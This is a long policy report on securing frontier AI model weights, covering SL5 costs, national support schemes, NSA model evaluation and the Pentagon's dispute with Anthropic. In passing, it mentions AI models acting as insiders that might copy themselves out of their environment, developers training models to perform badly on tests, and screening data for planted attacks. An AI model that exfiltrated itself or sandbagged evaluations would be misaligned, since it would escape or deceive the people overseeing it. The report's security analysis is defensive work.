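The Department of Energy is the most plausible host for private training. Gekker and colleagues call its sites and national laboratories "natural starting points" because they already protect nuclear materials and weapons information. Early partnerships there have focused on AI for science. In NSPM-11, the White House also directs the department to develop AI for national security missions through its Genesis Mission, with help from private companies, but that work again serves the government.

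In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for private data centres and power plants. Companies could train commercial models there, but the sites' main attraction is land and electricity. A data centre next to a guarded nuclear site would still be vulnerable to a bribed technician or a doctored chip unless its owner built it to a much higher security standard. No government site is publicly known to offer SL5 protection to a private training run.

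Nevo has proposed building this protection in stages. CAISI and the defence and energy departments would first study whether existing sites could be upgraded. The second stage would be small pilot sites that can run models but not train large ones. These could test equipment, serve government customers and act as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. After the pilots, the government would build full-scale sites, which it would own and operate with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories. The pilots are the most useful part for a company like the example developer, which could move a dangerous model into a shelter without rebuilding its own data centre.

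### Joint research

SL5 also depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. The experts behind the agenda ranked confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, fourth in importance and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. Neither was in their top ten when they also considered how hard each priority would be and how much others were already doing.

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 allows joint research of this kind but doesn't name any project. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to bring new hardware at least to the stage where it works in realistic conditions. IAPS suggests that DARPA add two programme managers, one for AI hardware and one for the physical supply chain. Adding them would cost very little, but the projects they run could be expensive.

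Money may not be enough to prevent sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data screened for hidden attacks before it enters the isolated network, but they concede that the best current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that the problem needs breakthroughs. RAND's 2024 list dealt only with theft and avoided measures that needed new science. The five-year minimum refers to RAND's levels, so reliable protection from sabotage could take longer.

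### What it costs and who pays

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would require "tens of billions in funding". This appears to be the only published figure, and it has no breakdown. Much of the money would presumably go to chips, power and buildings that a developer needs anyway, so the extra cost of security is unknown.

Suppose a site costs $30 billion, of which a fifth, or $6 billion, is for extra security. Spread over 15 years without interest, the extra security costs $400 million a year. Suppose also that it cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If a theft would cost the example company $400 million, the extra security saves the company an average of 0.09 × $400 million, or $36 million, a year. The company would refuse to pay for it unless somebody else covered at least $364 million a year, or 91 per cent of its cost.

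The site would be worth its cost to society only if a theft did more than about $4.4 billion of total harm ($400 million ÷ 0.09). If the whole $30 billion counted as a security cost, the threshold would be about $22 billion. On these figures, SL5 would waste money for a model whose theft would do $2.4 billion of harm, and cheaper measures would be better. A government should therefore estimate how much harm a model's theft would do before paying to protect it at this level.

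The main ways to pay would change the company's incentives differently.

| Method | Incentive for the example company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | It accepts once public money covers 91 per cent of the extra cost | It has a reason to exaggerate the cost and wait for a larger grant |
| Tax relief | A 25 per cent credit still leaves it paying $300 million a year | It is rewarded for spending, whether or not the security works, and may get nothing in a year without taxable profit |
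| Procurement tied to a verified level | It invests if the contracts add at least $364 million a year in profit | Companies that don't want government work can ignore it |
| Shared facility | Six developers could split the extra cost and pay $67 million each | One break-in could expose six companies |
| Common legal minimum | It pays because it may not operate otherwise, and its domestic competitors must pay too | The law can require only what is technically possible |

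Gekker and colleagues discuss all of these approaches. Sharing a site looks the most promising on the figures above, because public money would need to cover only $31 million a year for each company instead of $364 million. But that figure assumes six developers could fit into a site planned for one. In practice, they would share the guards, design work and approval process, but each would need its own chips and enclave. They would also have to trust the operator to keep their methods secret from each other.

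Contracts and laws that require a security level both need someone to verify that developers meet it. IAPS points out that a standard would also let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers, who might then pay a little towards it. These groups are unlikely to pay for SL5, because none of them bears most of the harm from a theft.

The best method probably differs by security level. If the agenda's estimates are right, developers can reach SL3 and SL4 with their own money, so a legal minimum could get them there without a large subsidy. The minimum would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by skipping the work. Nobody can build SL5 today, so public funding for research and pilot sites has to come before a legal requirement, and it has to last. Gekker and colleagues note that similar partnerships often run for more than 20 years, whereas the White House replaced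 its previous memorandum on AI and national security after 19 months.

### Would SL5 slow research?

SL5 would slow some research considerably. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity and collaboration, and SL5 has many of these. For example, RAND would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. If testing and signing the code for a four-hour experiment added two hours, a researcher who runs experiments one after another would complete a third fewer in the same time. With the same two-hour delay, an AI system that finishes an experiment in ten minutes would need 130 minutes, 13 times as long.

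Thiergart and colleagues try to limit this burden by letting AIs run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, where code does not need full human review. This helps with experiments that don't use the weights of the most valuable models, but retraining those models or studying their internals would still have to happen in an enclave.

Nevo replies that developing the tools for SL5 does not slow anyone down, since a company need not use them until a model becomes important enough. This is persuasive for publicly funded research and pilot sites, but less so for a company that has to lend its best engineers to the preparations. Using SL5 would still cause delay, and the case for accepting that delay has to rest on the harm a theft would do.

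### Would it favour the largest firms?

A fixed cost of $400 million a year is 0.8 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and 40 per cent for one that takes in $1 billion. Large developers also have more say in the rules. The draft standard's acknowledgements include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and former security leaders from Google. Their knowledge is valuable, but a smaller company might reasonably worry that they are more willing to accept certain expenses than it is.

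SL5 would exclude few additional competitors if training costs already keep small companies out. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier training runs to soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which only the richest companies and states could afford. But the example company is already at the frontier with 600 staff, and an extra $400 million a year could push it out.

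Applying SL5 only to models above a danger threshold would exempt most developers, and shared sites would help the rest. Belfield goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at heavily secured facilities. This would spread the cost, but it would also replace competition between developers with a single project, which is a much larger change than renting developers a secure building.

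### Is it out of reach?

Some of RAND's experts thought that no defence could hold up against a great power. One reply is that SL5 only has to make a successful attack unlikely. If each layer of defence independently had an even chance of stopping an attack, the four layers of SL4 would let about 6 per cent of attacks through, and the eight layers of SL5 about 0.4 per cent. But real layers often share a weakness, such as reliance on the same chip or administrator. If the eight layers were only as good as three independent ones, 12.5 per cent of attacks would succeed, twice as many as with four independent layers.

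The draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on links between sites, so that one flaw does not defeat both. The same principle would help the example company long before it could reach SL5. Its security lead could check whether any single password, supplier or person could open every barrier around the weights, and fix any such weakness first.

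## Finding support outside the United States

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, is about securing American AI, so a developer in London or Paris has to turn first to its own government. If the example company were British and leased its data centre near London, it could get free warnings and incident advice without a defence contract, and would have few legal duties. If it were French, it would have much heavier duties and less help designed for companies like it.

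### A developer based in Britain

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The example company trains models and runs them for customers, so it counts as both a "developer" and a "system operator", and most of the code applies to it. To follow the code, developers have to keep development and tuning in separate environments and protect any interface they offer to outside customers, for example by limiting how fast customers can query the model. They also have to document where public training data came from, and the code recommends recording each scraped page's address and the date it was scraped. If someone later reports that a site was planting doctored text last spring, the company can check whether it copied that site then.

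The clause on theft is much vaguer. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", but the code does not define "proportionate" or specify what kind of attacker to protect against. The security lead would face the same problem with this clause as with NIST's profile for companies that train models.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turns the 13 principles into a European standard. ETSI, an independent standards body with members from many countries, including Britain and the United States, adopted the text on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard, but this does not oblige any company to follow it. According to the trade association techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the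 standard also builds on the joint guidelines of 2023. Its main advantage over the British code is a companion document on how to assess conformance, so a customer could ask the company for an outside assessor's report. A good report would show that the company has basic protections in place, but not that it could keep out an intelligence service.

If the theft of 8 December happened to the British company, it would first call the NCSC, which advises victims and coordinates the government's response. The NCSC concentrates on incidents of national importance. In the year to August 2025 it supported 429 victims and classed 204 of the incidents as nationally significant. The theft of a frontier model would probably qualify, although the NCSC classifies incidents largely by harm to essential services, government or the economy, and a copied file may not have harmed any of these yet. The company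 would still have to hire a private firm to work out what the intruder did. The NCSC publishes a list of firms it has assessed for this work, including some assessed for handling attacks by states.

The NCSC's free Early Warning service is open to any British organisation that registers its internet addresses and domain names. The NCSC compares them with its data on malicious activity, some of which is not public, and alerts the organisation to any match. The American version of the example company can't enrol in the NSA's threat intelligence service for suppliers, because it has no defence contract. But Early Warning covers only activity visible from outside, so it would not reveal that one of the 40 people had taken a bribe.

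A British company can also lend an employee to the NCSC part-time through the Industry 100 scheme. The company keeps paying the salary, and once the employee passes security vetting, they work alongside government analysts. The employee can't share secrets with the company, but will probably have a better idea of which defences matter.

The NPSA's work covers staff, buildings and investors. It publishes advice on screening applicants and managing insiders, and runs a campaign about spies who approach people through professional networking sites. Its data centre guidance, written with the NCSC, has separate versions for owners and users, so the security lead could give the landlord the owners' version and keep the users' version. However, the NPSA's advice does not replace a search of intelligence files. British security vetting requires a sponsor and a post that needs it, much as in the United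 States, so the company cannot simply send the government 40 names to check.

### Testing a model and securing a company

The AI Security Institute, the best-known British institution in this field, mostly tests models. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Like CAISI's evaluations, such reports help prevent misuse of a model rather than theft of the model.

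The institute can even test models from developers it has no influence over. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of it a week later. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Defenders can use that result to prepare for attacks, but it doesn't show how secure Moonshot itself is.

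A British developer that works closely with the institute should therefore not assume that anyone in government has examined its security. It should ask the institute for an introduction to the NCSC and the NPSA, and agree with each on what it will examine.

### Britain's missing law

No British law requires a developer to protect model weights to a particular level. In early 2025 the UK government repeated its manifesto commitment to place binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026.

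More law applies to the company's data centre and owners. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and a bill introduced in November 2025 would require the larger ones to report serious incidents within 24 hours. That duty would fall on the landlord, who might have to tell a regulator about a theft before the company had decided what to say, so the security lead should check whether it is in force yet. A 2021 investment law also requires buyers to get government approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, including AI for cybersecurity.

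### A developer based in the European Union

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning parts of it into law. One of these is the EU, whose AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that a frontier model today would easily exceed. The duty applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including the American version of the example company if it sells there.

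A company can meet the duty by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the relevant part. Unlike any published American document, the chapter names the attackers that a developer must plan for. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that covers at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external threats as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with good attack equipment but no initial access to the target.

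This is almost exactly the attacker that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. If the ten professionals work for six months, they put in 60 person-months, a twentieth of what RAND assumes for a state hacking service at SL4. The EU minimum is therefore well below what a company would need to defend against a state.

Signatories must also include "other expected threat actors" in the goal. The NSA has said publicly that foreign intelligence services are targeting American AI labs, so a leading developer would find it hard to argue that it does not expect them. But the code lets the developer decide how much effort to expect from a state, and it lists no extra measures for defending against one.

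### What signatories have to do

Several of the listed measures would change how the example company works. It would need a register of every device and location that holds weights, and an alert whenever someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. It would have to review who and what can access the weights at least every six months, run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, and periodically test staff integrity. The code also treats AI models as possible insiders, so the company would have to isolate them in case one tries to copy itself out.

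The code recommends limiting the rate of output from any interface that can reach the weights. This is closer to a cap on outgoing data than anything in the finished American and joint guidance. However, the code does not specify a maximum rate, and a company may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

The security commitment has a large exemption. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. As Chinese companies release stronger models, more European developers will qualify. But an exempt developer may still have valuable training methods, and the code's security measures concentrate on weights. A small French company could discover a much cheaper way to train models and still have no security obligations under the code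 if its own models were less capable than Kimi K3.

The code's reporting rule is also much stricter than California's or New York's. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. This expressly includes the removal of weights by an unauthorised person, although "involved" is an awkward word for a model that was stolen. A reasonable suspicion is enough. The example company discovered its theft on 8 December, so if it had signed the code, it would have to report by 13 December, even though nobody has been hurt. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

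### Who enforces the code

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for those already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025. For companies that sign the code, the Commission says it will focus on whether they keep to it. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

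The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require changes, restrict or withdraw the model from sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Staff can report their employer securely through a whistleblower tool, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. An engineer who knows that the register of weight copies is fabricated could use this tool to report it.

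The fine influences a small developer's decision less than a large one's. The security measure described earlier costs $50 million a year and saves the company an average of $20 million, so the company needs another $30 million of benefit before it will pay for the measure. If its turnover is $2 billion, the largest possible fine is $60 million, and the company would need to face at least a 50 per cent chance of that fine each year to justify the spending. With $20 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $600 million, and a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Losing the right to sell the model in Europe may be a more serious threat to the smaller company.

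Enforcement also depends on whether the AI Office has enough specialists. The experts who led the chapter's drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and said they had assumed that only five to 15 companies would have these duties. A unit of that size could read those companies' security reports, but checking whether the reports are true would take much more work. The AI Office does not appear to have penalised anyone over model security so far.

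### What Europe offers in return

A French developer that finds an intruder in its systems would call CERT-FR, the response team of the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Every EU country has at least one such team. An EU law, NIS2, requires important organisations in 18 sectors to send their team or another national authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The recipient should respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and advise on limiting the damage if the victim asks.

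NIS2 covers cloud and data centre providers, so a developer's hosting provider will probably have these duties and receive this help. A company that only trains models may fall outside the listed sectors. It can still report incidents voluntarily, but national authorities may deal with mandatory reports first. At busy times, the hosting provider could therefore get a response before the developer whose model was stolen.

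ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, works mainly with governments and national teams and does not normally send responders to a private company. In its July 2026 plan, the European Commission gave ENISA many tasks, including guidance on AI-powered attacks and a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence. Most of these tasks protect other organisations from AI or help them use it. The closest to a service for developers is that ENISA "should explore ways to assist cooperation with AI providers" on threat intelligence. The EU also keeps a reserve of private responders on call, mainly for member states' authorities, and a developer would have to ask its own government to request their help.

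The Commission also plans to fund a European centre in 2027 that, like the British institute, would evaluate what AI models can do. An EU developer must therefore meet the most detailed security commitments in this comparison while relying on the same general emergency services as a water company or hospital.

### Advice shared by the Five Eyes

The security services of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publish common advice called Secure Innovation for technology companies. Their leaders launched its five principles in October 2023: know the threats, then secure the company's environment, products, partnerships and growth. Each country has its own version, and the five agreed on shared guidance a year after the launch.

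The agencies wrote the guidance for start-ups, and a developer with 600 staff should already have done much of what it suggests, such as making one board member responsible for security. The parts on investors and foreign expansion are more useful. Suppose a fund asks the example company for a technical briefing on its training methods before deciding whether to invest $300 million. Even if the fund never invests, it can pass on what it learned. The company should find out whose money the fund manages, show general results first, and withhold its methods until it has a signed agreement and a good reason to share them. The guidance does not include intelligence on particular funds. The company would have to ask its country's security service for that, and the service may not be able to answer.

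A 2024 amendment to Canadian law allows the country's intelligence service, CSIS, to share information with companies and universities to help them resist threats. CSIS had previously dealt mostly with the federal government. Strict limits on personal information still apply, but a Canadian developer such as Cohere could in principle receive a warning that CSIS would once have had to withhold.

### Australia and Japan

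Australia has gone further in making it safe to ask for help. Its cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, takes calls from companies at any hour and runs a free partnership programme, whose members can join a platform for exchanging technical warnings automatically. Since late 2024, a "limited use" rule has largely prevented officials from taking regulatory action against a company based on what it voluntarily tells the agency about an incident. Regulators can still act on the same facts if they learn them elsewhere. Even so, an Australian security lead can call on the first night of an incident without first asking a lawyer whether the protection is about to expire, as an American security lead must.

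Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency has run a small "cyber rescue" service since 2014 for organisations that face targeted espionage, and it would suit the example company well. Its team helps victims understand an intrusion and decide what to do first. The service was not set up for AI developers, and there is no publicly known case of it helping one.

In May 2025 Japan also began a clearance system for sensitive economic information, which can cover employees of private companies. The checks cover foreign ties, debts, criminal records and drug use, and require the person's consent. A cleared employee could receive government warnings that others cannot. But the system protects information that belongs to the state, so a developer cannot use it to vet people who handle only the company's own model weights. The Japanese example suggests that extending clearances to more private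 employees would not solve the vetting problem by itself.

### What China requires

Chinese rules focus heavily on reporting. Since 2021, makers of network products have had to tell the industry ministry about newly discovered flaws within 48 hours. Since November 2025, operators of ordinary networks have had to report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public must also register it with the internet regulator, though registration mostly concerns content.

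The Chinese government also seems to treat leading researchers as assets to guard. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had advised AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Little is known outside China about what protection its security agencies give developers in return. The flaw rule also matters to foreign companies. If one of the example company's suppliers also makes equipment in China, the Chinese government may learn of a flaw in that equipment before the example company can install a repair.

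### How the systems compare

| Place | Guidance specific to AI developers | Intelligence | Hands-on help | Legal duty to protect weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Several documents, none naming an attacker | Public advisories and FBI calls; more for military suppliers and partners | Scans for many, deeper testing for military suppliers | None federally; some states require published frameworks |
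| Britain | Voluntary code and a standard based on it | Early Warning, open to all organisations | NCSC advice in major incidents | None |
| EU | Detailed code with a minimum attacker | Mostly through national teams; an ENISA role is still an idea | National teams, with priority for mandatory reports | Yes, for the most advanced models |
| Australia | Mainly joint international guidance | Automatic exchange for partners | Round-the-clock incident advice | None specific to weights |
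| Japan | Mainly guidance on safe use and model testing | Possible for cleared staff | Rescue team for targeted espionage | None specific to weights |

Britain probably offers companies without a defence contract the easiest access to useful warnings, and the EU probably offers such companies the clearest minimum standard. None of the five publicly offers to test whether it can steal a developer's weights.

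European banks already undergo a similar test. Under an EU law in force since January 2025, large financial firms must, at least every three years, let testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack their live systems. The Bank of England has run a similar scheme since 2014. The testers are usually private, and regulators supervise the tests. A government could adapt this approach for AI developers without using its own hackers, though private testers would know less about what a foreign intelligence service can do.

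### A company spread over several countries

Suppose that the example company has its head office in the United States, 12 of the 40 people in London, its data centre in Finland, customers across the EU and a large investor in the Gulf. Several governments would have a reason to help it after the theft, but none could provide all the help it needs.

| Body | Connection to the company | What it can do | First deadline |
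|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Head office | Investigate and seek American records | None for this theft |
| British NCSC | London staff | Advise on the British part of the network | None for this theft |
| Finnish cyber centre and police | Data centre | Advise the landlord; search the building | 24 hours for the landlord, if NIS2 applies |
| EU AI Office | Sales in the EU | Receive the report and enforce the code | 13 December, if the company has signed |

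Who can search a server depends on where it is located. FBI agents have no police powers in Finland, but the United States and Finland both belong to a cybercrime treaty with a 24-hour contact network. American officials can use this network to ask Finland to preserve computer records, which must then be kept for at least 60 days. The company can examine its own logs without waiting for this process, so the lease should guarantee that its staff can reach the machines at night.

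Some warnings can be shared only with people of a certain nationality. If the FBI shares a classified report that only US citizens may see, the security lead cannot discuss it with the London team, even if the stolen password belongs to someone there. The company could ask the FBI to pass the report to British officials, who might then brief a vetted employee in London, but that could take days. An unclassified version would be quicker and could also go to the Finnish landlord if the report's sharing label allows it.

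The EU report may cause a sharper conflict. When signatories describe a model and its security to the AI Office, the Future of Life Institute text lets them remove details if national security laws require it, but the passage on incident reports mentions only removals required by other EU law. So if American officials order the company to keep part of the investigation secret, it may be unable to give the AI Office everything the code requires. The five-day deadline has an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which could allow more time, but lawyers should ask the AI Office before any incident how it interprets these passages.

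Export controls can cut off a company's own staff as well as its customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They focus on customers, but a similar order that covered weights could also stop the 12 people in London from doing their jobs, and might make it unlawful to keep the model in Finland.

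The company would struggle to move the weights back to the United States quickly, because a cap on data transfers meant to slow thieves would also slow the company. It could instead keep an encrypted copy in the United States and store the key separately, so that it could shut down the Finnish site without losing the model.

Even if the Gulf investor never has access to the weights, a board seat could give its representative the report on how the thief got in. American officials would also consider the investor's influence before granting a facility clearance. The company can limit both risks by restricting such reports to a small security committee that excludes the representative. It should settle this when it takes the money, since an investor is unlikely to give up information rights just after a theft.

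## Accepting help from agencies that also test, buy and restrict AI

A report on the example company's break-in could reach someone with other interests through an investor's board seat or through the NSA. The agency could help repair the damage, but it also judges how dangerous new models are, belongs to a department that buys them, and spies on foreign networks. In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the NSA had asked developers to pause some of their research.

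### What a developer risks by being candid

Suppose NSA specialists inspect the company's network and find an old backup of the weights on a poorly guarded server. They also find a flaw, unknown to the maker, in server software that thousands of organisations use.

Officials who test models might cite the backup as a reason to delay the company's next release, and officials who buy models might choose a competitor. The flaw also creates a conflict within the NSA, because its defenders would want the program's maker to fix it, while its hackers might want to use it against foreign networks. US agencies settle such disagreements under a charter that the White House published in 2017, which gives no vote to the company whose network revealed the flaw.

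The NSA has pursued both aims at once before. In the 1970s, according to a declassified agency history, it helped IBM strengthen the cipher that became the US standard, but also pressed for a 48-bit key instead of a 64-bit one. They settled on 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so the compromise cut that work by a factor of 256. The resulting cipher resisted clever attacks but was easier for anyone with enough computers to break by trying every key.

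A company that expects its weaknesses to count against it has a reason to hide them. Suppose the NSA's advice on the backup would save the example company $5 million on average, and a delayed launch would cost it $100 million. The company would do better financially by keeping quiet if it saw more than a 5 per cent chance that revealing the problem would cause the delay. In the earlier example, a theft did five times as much harm to others as to the company, so the same advice would be worth $30 million to society. Society would therefore benefit from disclosure up to a 30 per cent chance of delay, even if the whole $100 million counted as a social loss. Between 5 and 30 per cent, the company would have a financial reason to hide the problem even though society would be better off if it were revealed.

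### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave the NSA its main role in judging AI models. He told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber director and science adviser, the head of CISA, and others.

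Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Rubin, Gass and colleagues, lawyers who advise AI developers, give the deadline as 1 August. A developer could use the framework to ask whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

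The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the example company planned to give a model to partners on 1 March 2027, officials could have it from 30 January. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in industry wanted 14. In the same example, officials could have had the model from 1 December 2026 under the 90-day limit, or from 15 February 2027 under the 14-day one.

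The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It leaves powers under other laws intact, so officials could still require a licence. The Commerce Department's licensing order to Anthropic that month, for example, was based on export controls.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, because the criteria are classified and the public had no chance to comment on them. It also expects that a voluntary scheme could become a standard that companies find hard to refuse once their competitors join. A foreign developer might face objections at home to handing a model to an American spy agency. Keeping the test questions secret is useful, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published ones. But officials could publish the rules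 for choosing trusted partners without weakening the test.

### How the framework stood in late 2026

In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", which goes well beyond the covered ones. DiMolfetta noted that access could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or testing classified networks with it. Running a copy inside a government system would create another set of weights to guard, so the example company should ask which kind of access the agency wants before it agrees.

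Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any developer had supplied a model through it. No list of participants or covered models appears to have come out since. In August the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exclusion simplifies the programme but exempts the models for which an early test would matter most, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

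The NSA also uses these models. DiMolfetta cites *New York Times* reporting that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a model's hacking capabilities for itself may not be a neutral judge of how quickly others should get them. It might hold a model back too long, or approve it too easily to stay on good terms with the developer. But using a model on real networks probably teaches the agency's staff more about the danger than any benchmark could.

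Some of the government's dealings with developers are secret. According to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), the White House was working with companies on unpublished safety measures in August, and lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name any model, company or legal power.

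If that report is right, the order's voluntary framework describes only part of what happens. Officials may have given advice that developers freely chose to follow. But a developer that needs export licences and government contracts might follow such advice even if it disagreed, and no outsider could tell whether it had.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A developer can fall out with a government that is also its customer, as Anthropic did in 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier's products from military systems.

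Courts reached opposite results on the two designations, which were made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, and Judge Henderson dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Because the laws differ, neither ruling automatically cancels the other.

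The Pentagon has a serious argument that a model its developer can change or switch off might fail during a battle, and that officers might be unable to prevent it. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But nearly every developer that updates its models has some ability to influence them, and the same updates repair security flaws. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

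On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals give the prediction some support, but its strength also depends on how often the court let such rulings stand. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by early December.

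### Security help during a dispute

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 made the consequences of such disputes more general. It orders officials, where the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as well as contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely saw the section as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle. The memorandum names no company, and under its wording a single refusal would not be enough to require ending a contract.

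The waivers are only for relationships that national security requires. They can last up to a year and can cover threat intelligence sharing. An agency head must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense reads the section as shutting out Anthropic while letting the NSA keep using Mythos.

A waiver depends on what the government needs, so being in danger does not entitle a company to one. The memorandum also does not say whether officials can renew a waiver. If they could, and each renewal had an 80 per cent chance of approval, a company that relied on the NSA throughout a five-year project to build a more secure data centre would have about a 41 per cent chance (0.8^4) of getting the four renewals it needed.

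Much of the help covered by earlier sections does not depend on a contract, so a dispute should affect it less.

| Help | Does it require defence work? | Likely effect of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisories | No | None |
| FBI warnings and investigations | No | No formal effect, though the company may hesitate to call |
| CISA scans | No | No formal effect |
| NSA services for military suppliers | Yes | They could end with the contract, unless an agency grants a waiver |
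| NSA partnership under section 4(c) | No | Officials could decline to offer one |

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can keep working with security agencies during a dispute with the government. While Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA used its model, and the company consulted closely with officials about its cryptography findings. The NSA, CISA and FBI also listed Claude among the targets in their September advisory on distillation. However, most of this shows Anthropic helping the government. Any protection it received in return is not public, and a company whose model the NSA doesn't want would have less bargaining power.

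A friendly contact at one agency also may not prevent trouble with another. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export control dispute, DiMolfetta reported, so even a spy agency could not rely on a model that another department had restricted.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.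 Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, which is probably much of the reason Anthropic was more open about them.

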